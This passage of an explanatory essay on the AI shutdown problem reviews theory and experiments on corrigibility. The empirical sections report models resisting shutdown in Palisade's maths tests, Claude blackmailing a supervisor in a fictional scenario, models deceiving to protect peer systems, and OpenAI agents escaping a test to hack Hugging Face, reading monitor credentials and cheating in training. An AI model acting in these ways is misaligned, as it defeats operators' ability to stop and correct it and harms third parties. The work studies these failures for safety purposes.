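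Carey then changes the design so that the robot has to shut down on command, whatever it has inferred. The doctor can now order the mild treatment and shut down any robot that disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. The result supports the old engineering preference for a small, separate stop mechanism that someone has checked carefully. But the losses return if the faulty robot finds a way to avoid situations where the button works.

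### When the robot doubts the answer, or knows more

Neth argues that deference isn't guaranteed even if the programmers make no mistakes. The 2017 result is related to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. That theorem requires an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may reasonably refuse information, since some information is misleading. Exact updating is also so hard to compute that real machines would have to approximate it, and a sensible machine would allow for its own errors. Neth shows that such agents will refuse free information in some situations, but not whether those situations would be common.

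The robot might also misunderstand the human. In Neth's example, a more confident Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But if Rob misheard yes as no, or no as yes, 2% of the time and followed whatever answer he heard, asking would be worth only about 39.7, so he would book without asking.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with information the human lacks will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For example, an agent might be moving a company's files when an alarm warns that the disk is about to fill up. An administrator who knew only about the alarm would be right to stop the agent, but the agent might know that it is about to free half the disk. Letting the two exchange a few messages never lowers the best result they can achieve together,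 but in some versions of the game it makes the robot defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will obey properly under four conditions, one of which is that it knows everything the human has observed. That condition fails when an operator steps in because she has noticed something the agent missed.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the wider problem in 2015. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted an agent that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. They called such an agent corrigible.

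One obvious design gives the agent an ordinary goal, which changes to shutting down when someone presses a button. The agent then has a reason to prevent or cause the press, depending on which goal it expects to score more on. Soares and colleagues tried to balance the two scores exactly, so that the agent would be indifferent to whether the button was pressed. Carey found that a simple version of this is fragile, because the agent will avoid the button if it can gain anything by doing so, for instance by reusing the button's hardware.

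The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that this difficulty affects a broad class of agents. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem rests on six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
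- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind swapping one possible outcome for another that it likes equally well.
- It plans ahead by predicting what it will choose at the next step.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose an agent's three options differ only in the probability of shutdown: 20% if it leaves the shutdown button alone, 5% if it blocks the button, and 90% if it tries to press it. An agent that prefers to keep running will reliably block the button, and one that prefers shutdown will reliably try to press it. Only an agent with no preference can be relied on to leave the button alone, and Thornley argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference.

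A designer would want to keep most of the conditions because they describe ordinary competent planning. The last is the natural one to give up, and a designer could try to do this by training the agent to dislike tampering. But Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike would persist in new situations.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that neither Thornley's proof nor instrumental convergence shows that people would be unable to shut down an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent). He does not dispute the proof itself.

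Staying on helps with many goals taken individually, but an agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want, and staying on against their wishes would conflict with that goal. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals. An argument from instrumental convergence to disaster therefore needs further premises about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Thorstad thinks nobody has adequately defended such premises, and he considers experiments on shutdown resistance too limited to support them.

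Thorstad replies to Thornley with the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The dog's preference changes once it has been asked. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request would give the agent evidence that carrying on is dangerous, as in the off-switch game. It would also make tampering an act of disobedience, which would be a reason against tampering for an agent that cared about human wishes. Thorstad accepts that training may not produce an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks such an agent is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

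This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorem to extinction, but it is less reassuring about the agent. Carey's faulty robot understood the doctor's order perfectly and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Thorstad's answer works for an agent that already wants roughly what people want, and an operator who decides to switch hers off may have just found out that it doesn't. She also needs the switch for harms far smaller than extinction. An agent could empty a company's bank account, for example, without interfering with most of its other goals.

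Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that every set of goals that fits an agent's training is equally likely. Few of those sets favour shutting down in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad replies that training carries over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

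His last objection is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs may be less useful. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents, which collect coins on a small grid, to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in both short and long runs but does not favour either, so it has no reason to prolong its own running. By the researchers' measures, the agents learned to behave this way almost perfectly. But suppose an agent could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long run, while one that picked between them at random would average 50.5 coins. A delivery robot with the same indifference might not recharge its battery.

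Thorstad calls this a safety tax. The researchers recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely a machine would be to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the theory has not answered that question.

### Ignoring interruptions, or seeking shutdown

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) deals with systems that learn while people use them and sometimes stop them. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for cleaning the kitchen and 6 for the corridor, but half the time staff order it out of the kitchen and it earns nothing. A robot that learns from its average results will value the kitchen at 5 points and start avoiding it. The interruptions have changed what it learned, and a more capable robot might learn to avoid the staff instead.

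Some learning methods don't have this problem. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a step by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next, even if someone forces it to do something else. The robot therefore still values entering the kitchen at 10. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as behaving as if the interruption were certain not to happen. Orseau and Armstrong showed that, with limits on how often people interrupt, Q-learning eventually learns the same behaviour as it would have learned without interruptions. They also adapted some other methods to do this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only in the long run, so it is not a general property of deployed agents.

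Cursor's method learns from the current model's own actions, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not automatically apply to it. If a company using such a method counted every session that a user stopped as a failure, training would favour whatever made users less likely to stop the agent, whether that was better work or hiding mistakes.

An interruptible robot also learns nothing from being interrupted. If staff keep ordering it out of the kitchen because people are cooking, it will keep coming back. The robot in the off-switch game would treat each order as evidence that cleaning at that hour is a mistake. So Orseau and Armstrong's design protects the switch by discarding information that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rely on.

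Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), propose giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal. To get useful work out of it, its operators put the off button out of reach and promise to press it once the work is done. If they worry about hacking, they can lock the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. A system that acquires the skill will use it to turn itself off, so the button works as a tripwire. Shutdown is also easier to define than human flourishing, and a system that has shut down can't go on gathering resources to make sure it succeeded.

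Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because they would manipulate people into turning them off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that successful manipulation would lead to nothing worse than a shutdown, after which people could start again with another system. This answers the worry about quiet persuasion well, but the worry about threats less well. A commenter on a draft of their paper pointed out that the quickest way for a system to get people to shut it down may be to do something terrible. The risk of being turned off can deter an AI system from threatening to blow up a building to get money for a staples factory, but it would not deter a system that seeks shutdown. Another commenter suggested that people should commit to giving in at once, since they would lose only the system's work. That would not help if the system caused the harm without threatening first.

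Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development and giving deployed ones other goals. Developers would then avoid selling a product that tries to get itself shut down, but the systems the public uses would lack the tripwire.

Conitzer tries to make manipulation unnecessary. The system's primary goal is to reach its off button, and it works on a useful task for as long as it can't. He puts it inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can easily escape it. For example, the inner sandbox might open if anyone visits a certain website, and a system able to manipulate people could presumably get someone to do so. If the system manipulates people in a more harmful way instead,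 Conitzer concludes that the inner sandbox was too strong.

He acknowledges that a proof of safety would require every dangerous level of ability to lie above a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers would also have to test a system between those levels before building a stronger one. That system would have to press the button immediately, and the developers would then have to stop. The design's advantage over safe interruptibility is that nobody has to notice the danger and give an order.

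After the system turns itself off, its operator could still strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, and could do the same after the next shutdown. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep benefiting from a system when they ought to turn it off. He also imagines a system that works for years, until people depend on it heavily, and then reaches the button. Its operator would be under great pressure to restart it that day, before anyone had worked out how it got there.

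## Palisade Research's experiments: do models interfere with their own shutdown?

Theories of the off switch describe idealised agents, so an operator can't rely on them to predict what today's language models do when somebody tries to stop them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, began testing this in 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a list of simple maths problems.

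### The maths test

Each model worked in a sandbox, where a program gave it one problem at a time. Partway through the list, the model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut down the machine. A model that complied made the request and let the machine turn off with the task unfinished. Schlatter and colleagues counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and continued with the problems. They did not count trials in which the model looked for a way around the shutdown but then let it happen.

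The researchers varied what they told the models about shutdown. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they were not told to allow it, and six did when they were. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always let the machine shut down unless the researchers told them to avoid shutdown.

Interfering once in 1,000 trials is a low threshold, and the rates varied greatly. The table combines figures that Thorstad and ScienceAlert quote for the three models that resisted most when they had no instruction. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

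| Instruction to the model | Grok 4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 93% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% | 2% | 0% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% | – | – |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | 2% | – | – |
| Allow shutdown (placed in the system prompt) | 97% | – | – |

The high rates in the first row are not very surprising, because nobody had told these models to allow the shutdown. Grok 4's results in the next two rows are more worrying. Most people would understand an instruction to allow a shutdown even if it interrupts their work, but Grok 4 still interfered two times out of three.

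ScienceAlert lists GPT-5 among the models that resisted shutdown despite an instruction to allow it, while Thorstad gives GPT-5's resistance rate as 0%. Both could be right if GPT-5 resisted in only a few trials, or only when the instruction was in the system prompt.

The first four rows give results for instructions in the user's message, and the last row gives results for instructions in the system prompt, which an operator writes. Companies train models to give the system prompt more weight than what a user types, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. Palisade could not explain this. It is bad news for operators, because a business would naturally put a standing instruction to accept shutdown there.

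### Finishing the task or staying alive

Palisade favors the explanation that training has given models a strong tendency to finish tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, so it learns to get past whatever is in the way. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that a person announcing a shutdown "just reads like another obstacle". Palisade says these models "go hard" at their tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt.

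A model might also have a preference for staying on that doesn't depend on the task. Palisade tested for this by adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again if the computer shut down. Every model it tested with this warning resisted shutdown more often. This is Palisade's best evidence for self-preservation, but it is weak. Palisade thought the models probably recognised the warning as fiction. The models had also trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being turned off, and a model could continue such a story without any lasting preference about its own survival.

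The simplest explanation is that the instructions conflicted. The researchers had told the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

They built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter definition of compliance. The model had to request the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice, so even trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure. Gemini complied 7% of the time without warning, and 84% of the time when the researchers had told it beforehand that a shutdown might come and that it must comply.

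The researchers then read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. Every time it failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it had also written that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

So Palisade changed the message to make clear that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else, and that the way to accept it was to keep requesting problems. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 where the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. With the same wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in at least 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown order arrived after they had submitted their answers, when shutdown could no longer interrupt the task.

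BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check of both findings. In Palisade's set-up, with an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. It resisted in no runs with DeepMind's wording.

By the 3/p rule for rare failures, 1,000 runs without a failure make a true failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely, while 100 runs without a failure only make a rate above about 3% unlikely. At a rate of 0.3%, an operator whose agents receive a million stop requests would see about 3,000 failures. DeepMind's researchers did not claim their wording would work everywhere, and they expected resistance might return in a modified version of the test.

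### What Palisade and DeepMind disagree about

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the two groups mostly agreed. Palisade also thought the models were trying to finish their task, and had never claimed that they were trying to survive. But an instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He also argued that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes or produces a given behaviour, so what matters is how hard they had to look. Palisade had found resistance on roughly its second attempt.

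Readers of the DeepMind post also doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared the test to a maths quiz where someone has told you to let them take your pen if they ask. Few people would hide the pen. The researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice in an escape room announced that picking up the key would end the game early, many players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

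Another commenter objected that even if clear instructions stop the behaviour, the models had still worked out that staying on would help them finish their tasks, which is the reasoning theorists had predicted. As companies train models on longer tasks, the commenter argued, this reasoning may become stronger relative to the instructions. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model whose goal comes from its instructions is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, because the instructions can also include a rule about accepting shutdown.

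Palisade and DeepMind can both be right about the models in these tests. Conflicting instructions are the best explanation of Gemini's behaviour, and neither group infers a survival instinct from it. The practical problem is that an operator has to word the instruction correctly before she needs it. Palisade's researchers tried to write clear instructions, and several of their attempts worked less well than DeepMind's.

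### From maths problems to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. He gives four reasons not to conclude from this that people couldn't stop a model that was about to cause a catastrophe.

He points out that nothing in Palisade's test would have caused significant harm. That is true, and a model might well behave differently if it knew that carrying on would hurt people. But the task was also trivial, and some models still interfered with a shutdown to finish a few sums. Researchers can't stage a real catastrophe, so any evidence about one has to come from simulations.

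Thorstad also warns against generalising from one study of one task. Others have since reproduced the basic result, but mostly with the same maths problems. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, an explicit instruction again reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. These results weaken Thorstad's objection, though later tests on programming tasks confirm that a model's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

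His third reason is that most of the problem lies with Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. This fits the results for instructions in the user's message, but it fits the system prompt results less well, since o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of those trials. In Palisade's earlier tests, OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47% of trials even though it was told to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. The results for the other twelve models also do little to reduce the risk for a business that runs its agents on Grok 4.

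Thorstad's last and strongest reason is DeepMind's result with clearer instructions, although DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model for which the test mattered most. He concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear and explain the reasons for them, which is good advice whether or not one expects a catastrophe.

### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model would pressure the person planning to shut it down. In the best-known scenario, described by Thorstad, the model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

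Models from many developers misbehaved in scenarios like this one. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. In Palisade's maths test, the same model always allowed the shutdown unless told to avoid it. A model can therefore do well on one shutdown test and very badly on another.

The researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of preventing it, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real employer. But the scenario covers a possibility that Palisade's test left out, which is that a supervisor with a working off switch may decide not to press it because of what the model has threatened to do.

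Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The company now thinks the behaviour came largely from pre-training and that its safety training failed to remove it. Most of that safety training was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses.

Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem show why a perfect score needs careful interpretation. Its researchers first trained a model on examples of its own good behaviour in situations very like the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice.

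The advice conversations are more reassuring because they don't resemble the test. A company can train a model to pass a known test without changing what it does elsewhere. After training on artificial scenarios of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation.

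### Do newer models stop when asked?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the later tests and covers seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents partway through programming tasks, then looked at what each model did next. Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons, is one of the researchers.

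The researchers used two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and a collection of real developers' sessions called SWE-chat. The six requests included a plain order to stop and a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget. Agents could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests in total, covering 50 tasks or sessions from each source, all six requests and ten points of interruption.

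The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weights model, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller version in which agents could not check who had sent the request. In another test, they hid a false stop request in a file or database result that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore such a request. Otherwise, anyone who can edit a file could turn the agent off. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench tasks.

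| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

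Without a signature to check, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop but obeyed only one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both kinds. The most obedient agents were also among the easiest for a stranger to stop, so an operator can't judge an agent by its obedience alone. The signature check takes little work to build and largely solved this problem for Fable 5.

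On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Going by the overall failure rate, that is roughly 180 of 21,000 tests. Many of the agents' stated reasons concerned unfinished work, which supports Palisade's explanation. In one response to the budget notice, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, but few of the agents that gave this reason used the signature check, which would have shown whether the request was genuine.

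Biyani and colleagues checked how easily a model could recognise these tests by having two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The programming benchmarks scored above 0.9 out of 1, so they were easy to recognise. The SWE-chat tests averaged 0.79, about the same as records of genuine use. The low failure rate on SWE-chat is therefore somewhat better evidence of how models behave in real use, at least for programming.

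Grok 4's 72% in Palisade's test and Grok 4.6's rates in the study by Biyani and colleagues don't show that resistance has collapsed, because the two tests measured different behavior. Palisade tested whether a model would interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues tested whether it would stop when asked, and their agents had no mechanism to interfere with. There is good evidence that Claude's resistance has fallen on the blackmail test. The evidence for other models is encouraging but indirect.

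OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes 2026 experiments at two University of California campuses that found a new kind of interference. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, though nobody had told them to. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to care about its own survival, but both are a concern for a business that uses one AI system to supervise another.

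In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also found recent models from several companies taking unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces, sometimes secretly. The researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models or predict behaviour in ordinary use.

### Resistance as a side effect of training

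Developers can also make shutdown resistance more likely by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find small, ordinary-looking training datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 such datasets across eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

In a study with human experts, the researchers used 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. About 67% of them, or about 43, made a model more likely to resist shutdown. At most eight of these were designed to have that effect, so at least 35 had it although they were designed to produce something else.

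Ye and colleagues offer a mundane explanation for this result. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. Further training on almost anything may have made it more likely to answer the question directly, and some of its answers then counted as resistance. The study tested small models on single answers, so it measured what they wrote about shutdown, not whether they would interfere with one. Some of the effects also disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Still, a developer that updates a model every few hours, as Cursor does, has a reason to repeat its shutdown tests on each version.

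### Stopping a model from outside

In Palisade's test, the shutdown mechanism was inside the sandbox where the model was working, so the model could reach it. The model itself ran elsewhere. If o3 had allowed the shutdown, the sandbox would have stopped, but o3 would have gone on answering other customers from servers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could have cut off Palisade's account or withdrawn o3 altogether, and nothing o3 did in the sandbox would have prevented this.

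These experiments show that some models will interfere with a switch they can reach, which is a good reason to put the switch out of their reach. They can't show whether a model could prevent an operator from shutting it down from outside. A model might do that by breaking into the operator's systems or copying itself to other machines, which would test its ability as much as its obedience. Palisade Research planned to study self-replication next.

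A model could also prevent an outside shutdown by influencing the person who would order it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score in their test. The test also recorded only the agent's reply and did not check whether anything had shut down, so an agent's agreement to stop is weak evidence that it would.

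The operator also has to notice when a request has failed. In the runs without a signature check, 77% of the responses that failed to comply contained neither a refusal nor a request for more time. The agent continued its task, and an operator watching only for refusals would have missed the failure.

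## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: stopping what the operator has not noticed

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that only OpenAI staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, took part with its usual safeguards reduced.

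The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They should have been easy to stop, because OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on and the research model had no customers to object to a shutdown. But OpenAI did not find out about the attack until a week after it had ended.

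### How long it took to notice

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July and kept extending their access until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about agents interfering with its own systems. Staff began stopping test runs that day but did not connect them to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials that OpenAI listed, after its own break-in, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its responsibility.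 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, and a bill on emergency shutdown, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet, 8 July | OpenAI begins stopping runs, 19 July | almost 12 days |
| Agents first obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | OpenAI begins stopping runs, 19 July | 8½ days |
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, 20 July | 7 days |
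| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring software raises the alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping runs, 19 July | 5½ hours |

The last delay is close to the four or five hours that Anthropic needed to withdraw Fable 5 after the government's order. Stopping every run the instant the alert arrived would have shortened the 8½ days by less than 3%, because for almost all of that time OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop.

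OpenAI took even longer to learn that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. It found out in August, six to eleven weeks later. Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack there and announced it. When the victim doesn't notice or doesn't say anything, the operator has only its own monitoring to rely on.

### Who stopped the attack

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research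 model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of these agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget together. Nobody has publicly explained why they stopped. The attack had already lost most of its participants when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

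The biggest reduction in the attack may therefore have been an accident, and the victim stopped what remained. Uncomfortably, the investigators could not establish why so many agents stopped at once, even though they worked on OpenAI's premises with its staff. An operator that can't explain why its agents stopped will also struggle to tell whether they would have stopped if asked.

### The warnings before the attack

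OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or did not act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were leaving each other messages. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

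OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for their advice. Agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so the responders may have thought the activity was a slightly messy version of what the test was meant to produce. Operators' usual reasons for keeping a system on don't explain the advice, because this run earned no revenue and nobody depended on it. Stopping it would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result.

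The agents then overloaded a shared internal service, which failed on 4 July. This time OpenAI stopped the tests. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaw they had exploited and reported it to the software's maker. It let the tests restart on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC agents were on the public internet again.

The pause failed because OpenAI had repaired one piece of software and then restarted models that were good at finding the next flaw. After two days, the managers responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or what it meant, although the staff who responded on 27 June had seen it.

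### What the models learned while nobody was watching

The weeks of unnoticed activity also affected the research model. Some of its training took place while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got the original through a fault in the set-up, copied it and received a good score, so the training algorithm made that kind of cheating more likely.

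OpenAI's researchers reviewed the reasoning the model had written during one of its training runs. The model had tried to probe systems outside its task more often as training continued. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those containing data the agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

Here the argument for keeping a system running becomes an argument for stopping it, because more experience improves a system only if somebody checks what it is learning. Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer had learned to avoid edits by asking questions, and they corrected the reward. OpenAI's model kept learning from a fault that nobody had recognised, so each extra week of running probably made it worse.

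The test also contained tasks that may have had no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to end up on the board. This fits Palisade's view that models resist shutdown to finish their tasks.

### What OpenAI shut off, and how it checked

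ExploitGym runs were still going when the alert arrived on 19 July, and some used a second internal model from the same family as Astra. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's research systems. They also read hundreds of stored credentials, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI did not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

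By the next day OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from starting. Responders shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and denied research agents outbound network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, a little-used one that staff had missed.

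The last version was on OpenAI's own computers, and the company took ten days from the first stops to find it and turn it off. An operator with thousands of experiments running needs to know which of them use a given model. OpenAI said in August that it was developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by task, agent or type of work, so its staff probably had to do much of this by hand in July.

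OpenAI wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised, began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch, and moved the model's weights into restricted storage. It also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings. OpenAI's report does not explain how the company established that no other copy was running. The version that turned up on 29 July shows that the first search was incomplete.

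### Did any agent try to prevent it?

OpenAI's report does not describe any agent resisting the shutdown, and does not mention whether anyone looked for resistance. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited METR's investigators to a period ending on 13 July, six days before the first stops, so they could not settle the question. There is therefore no good evidence either way about whether agents resisted.

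Earlier, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, some did not seem to realise that anyone had acted against them. One got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded or down for maintenance, and decided to wait. Another told the others that a credential no longer worked.

Many agents also risked their own runs to benefit the group. Some recruited agents that were low on budget to try experiments that could crash them permanently, and one required any volunteer to "accept permadeath". Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving it up, but concluded, "Sacrifice rational." These choices are hard to reconcile with a strong drive to stay running. But the agents made them to help other agents cheat, which OpenAI did not want, so they might not have stopped for OpenAI.

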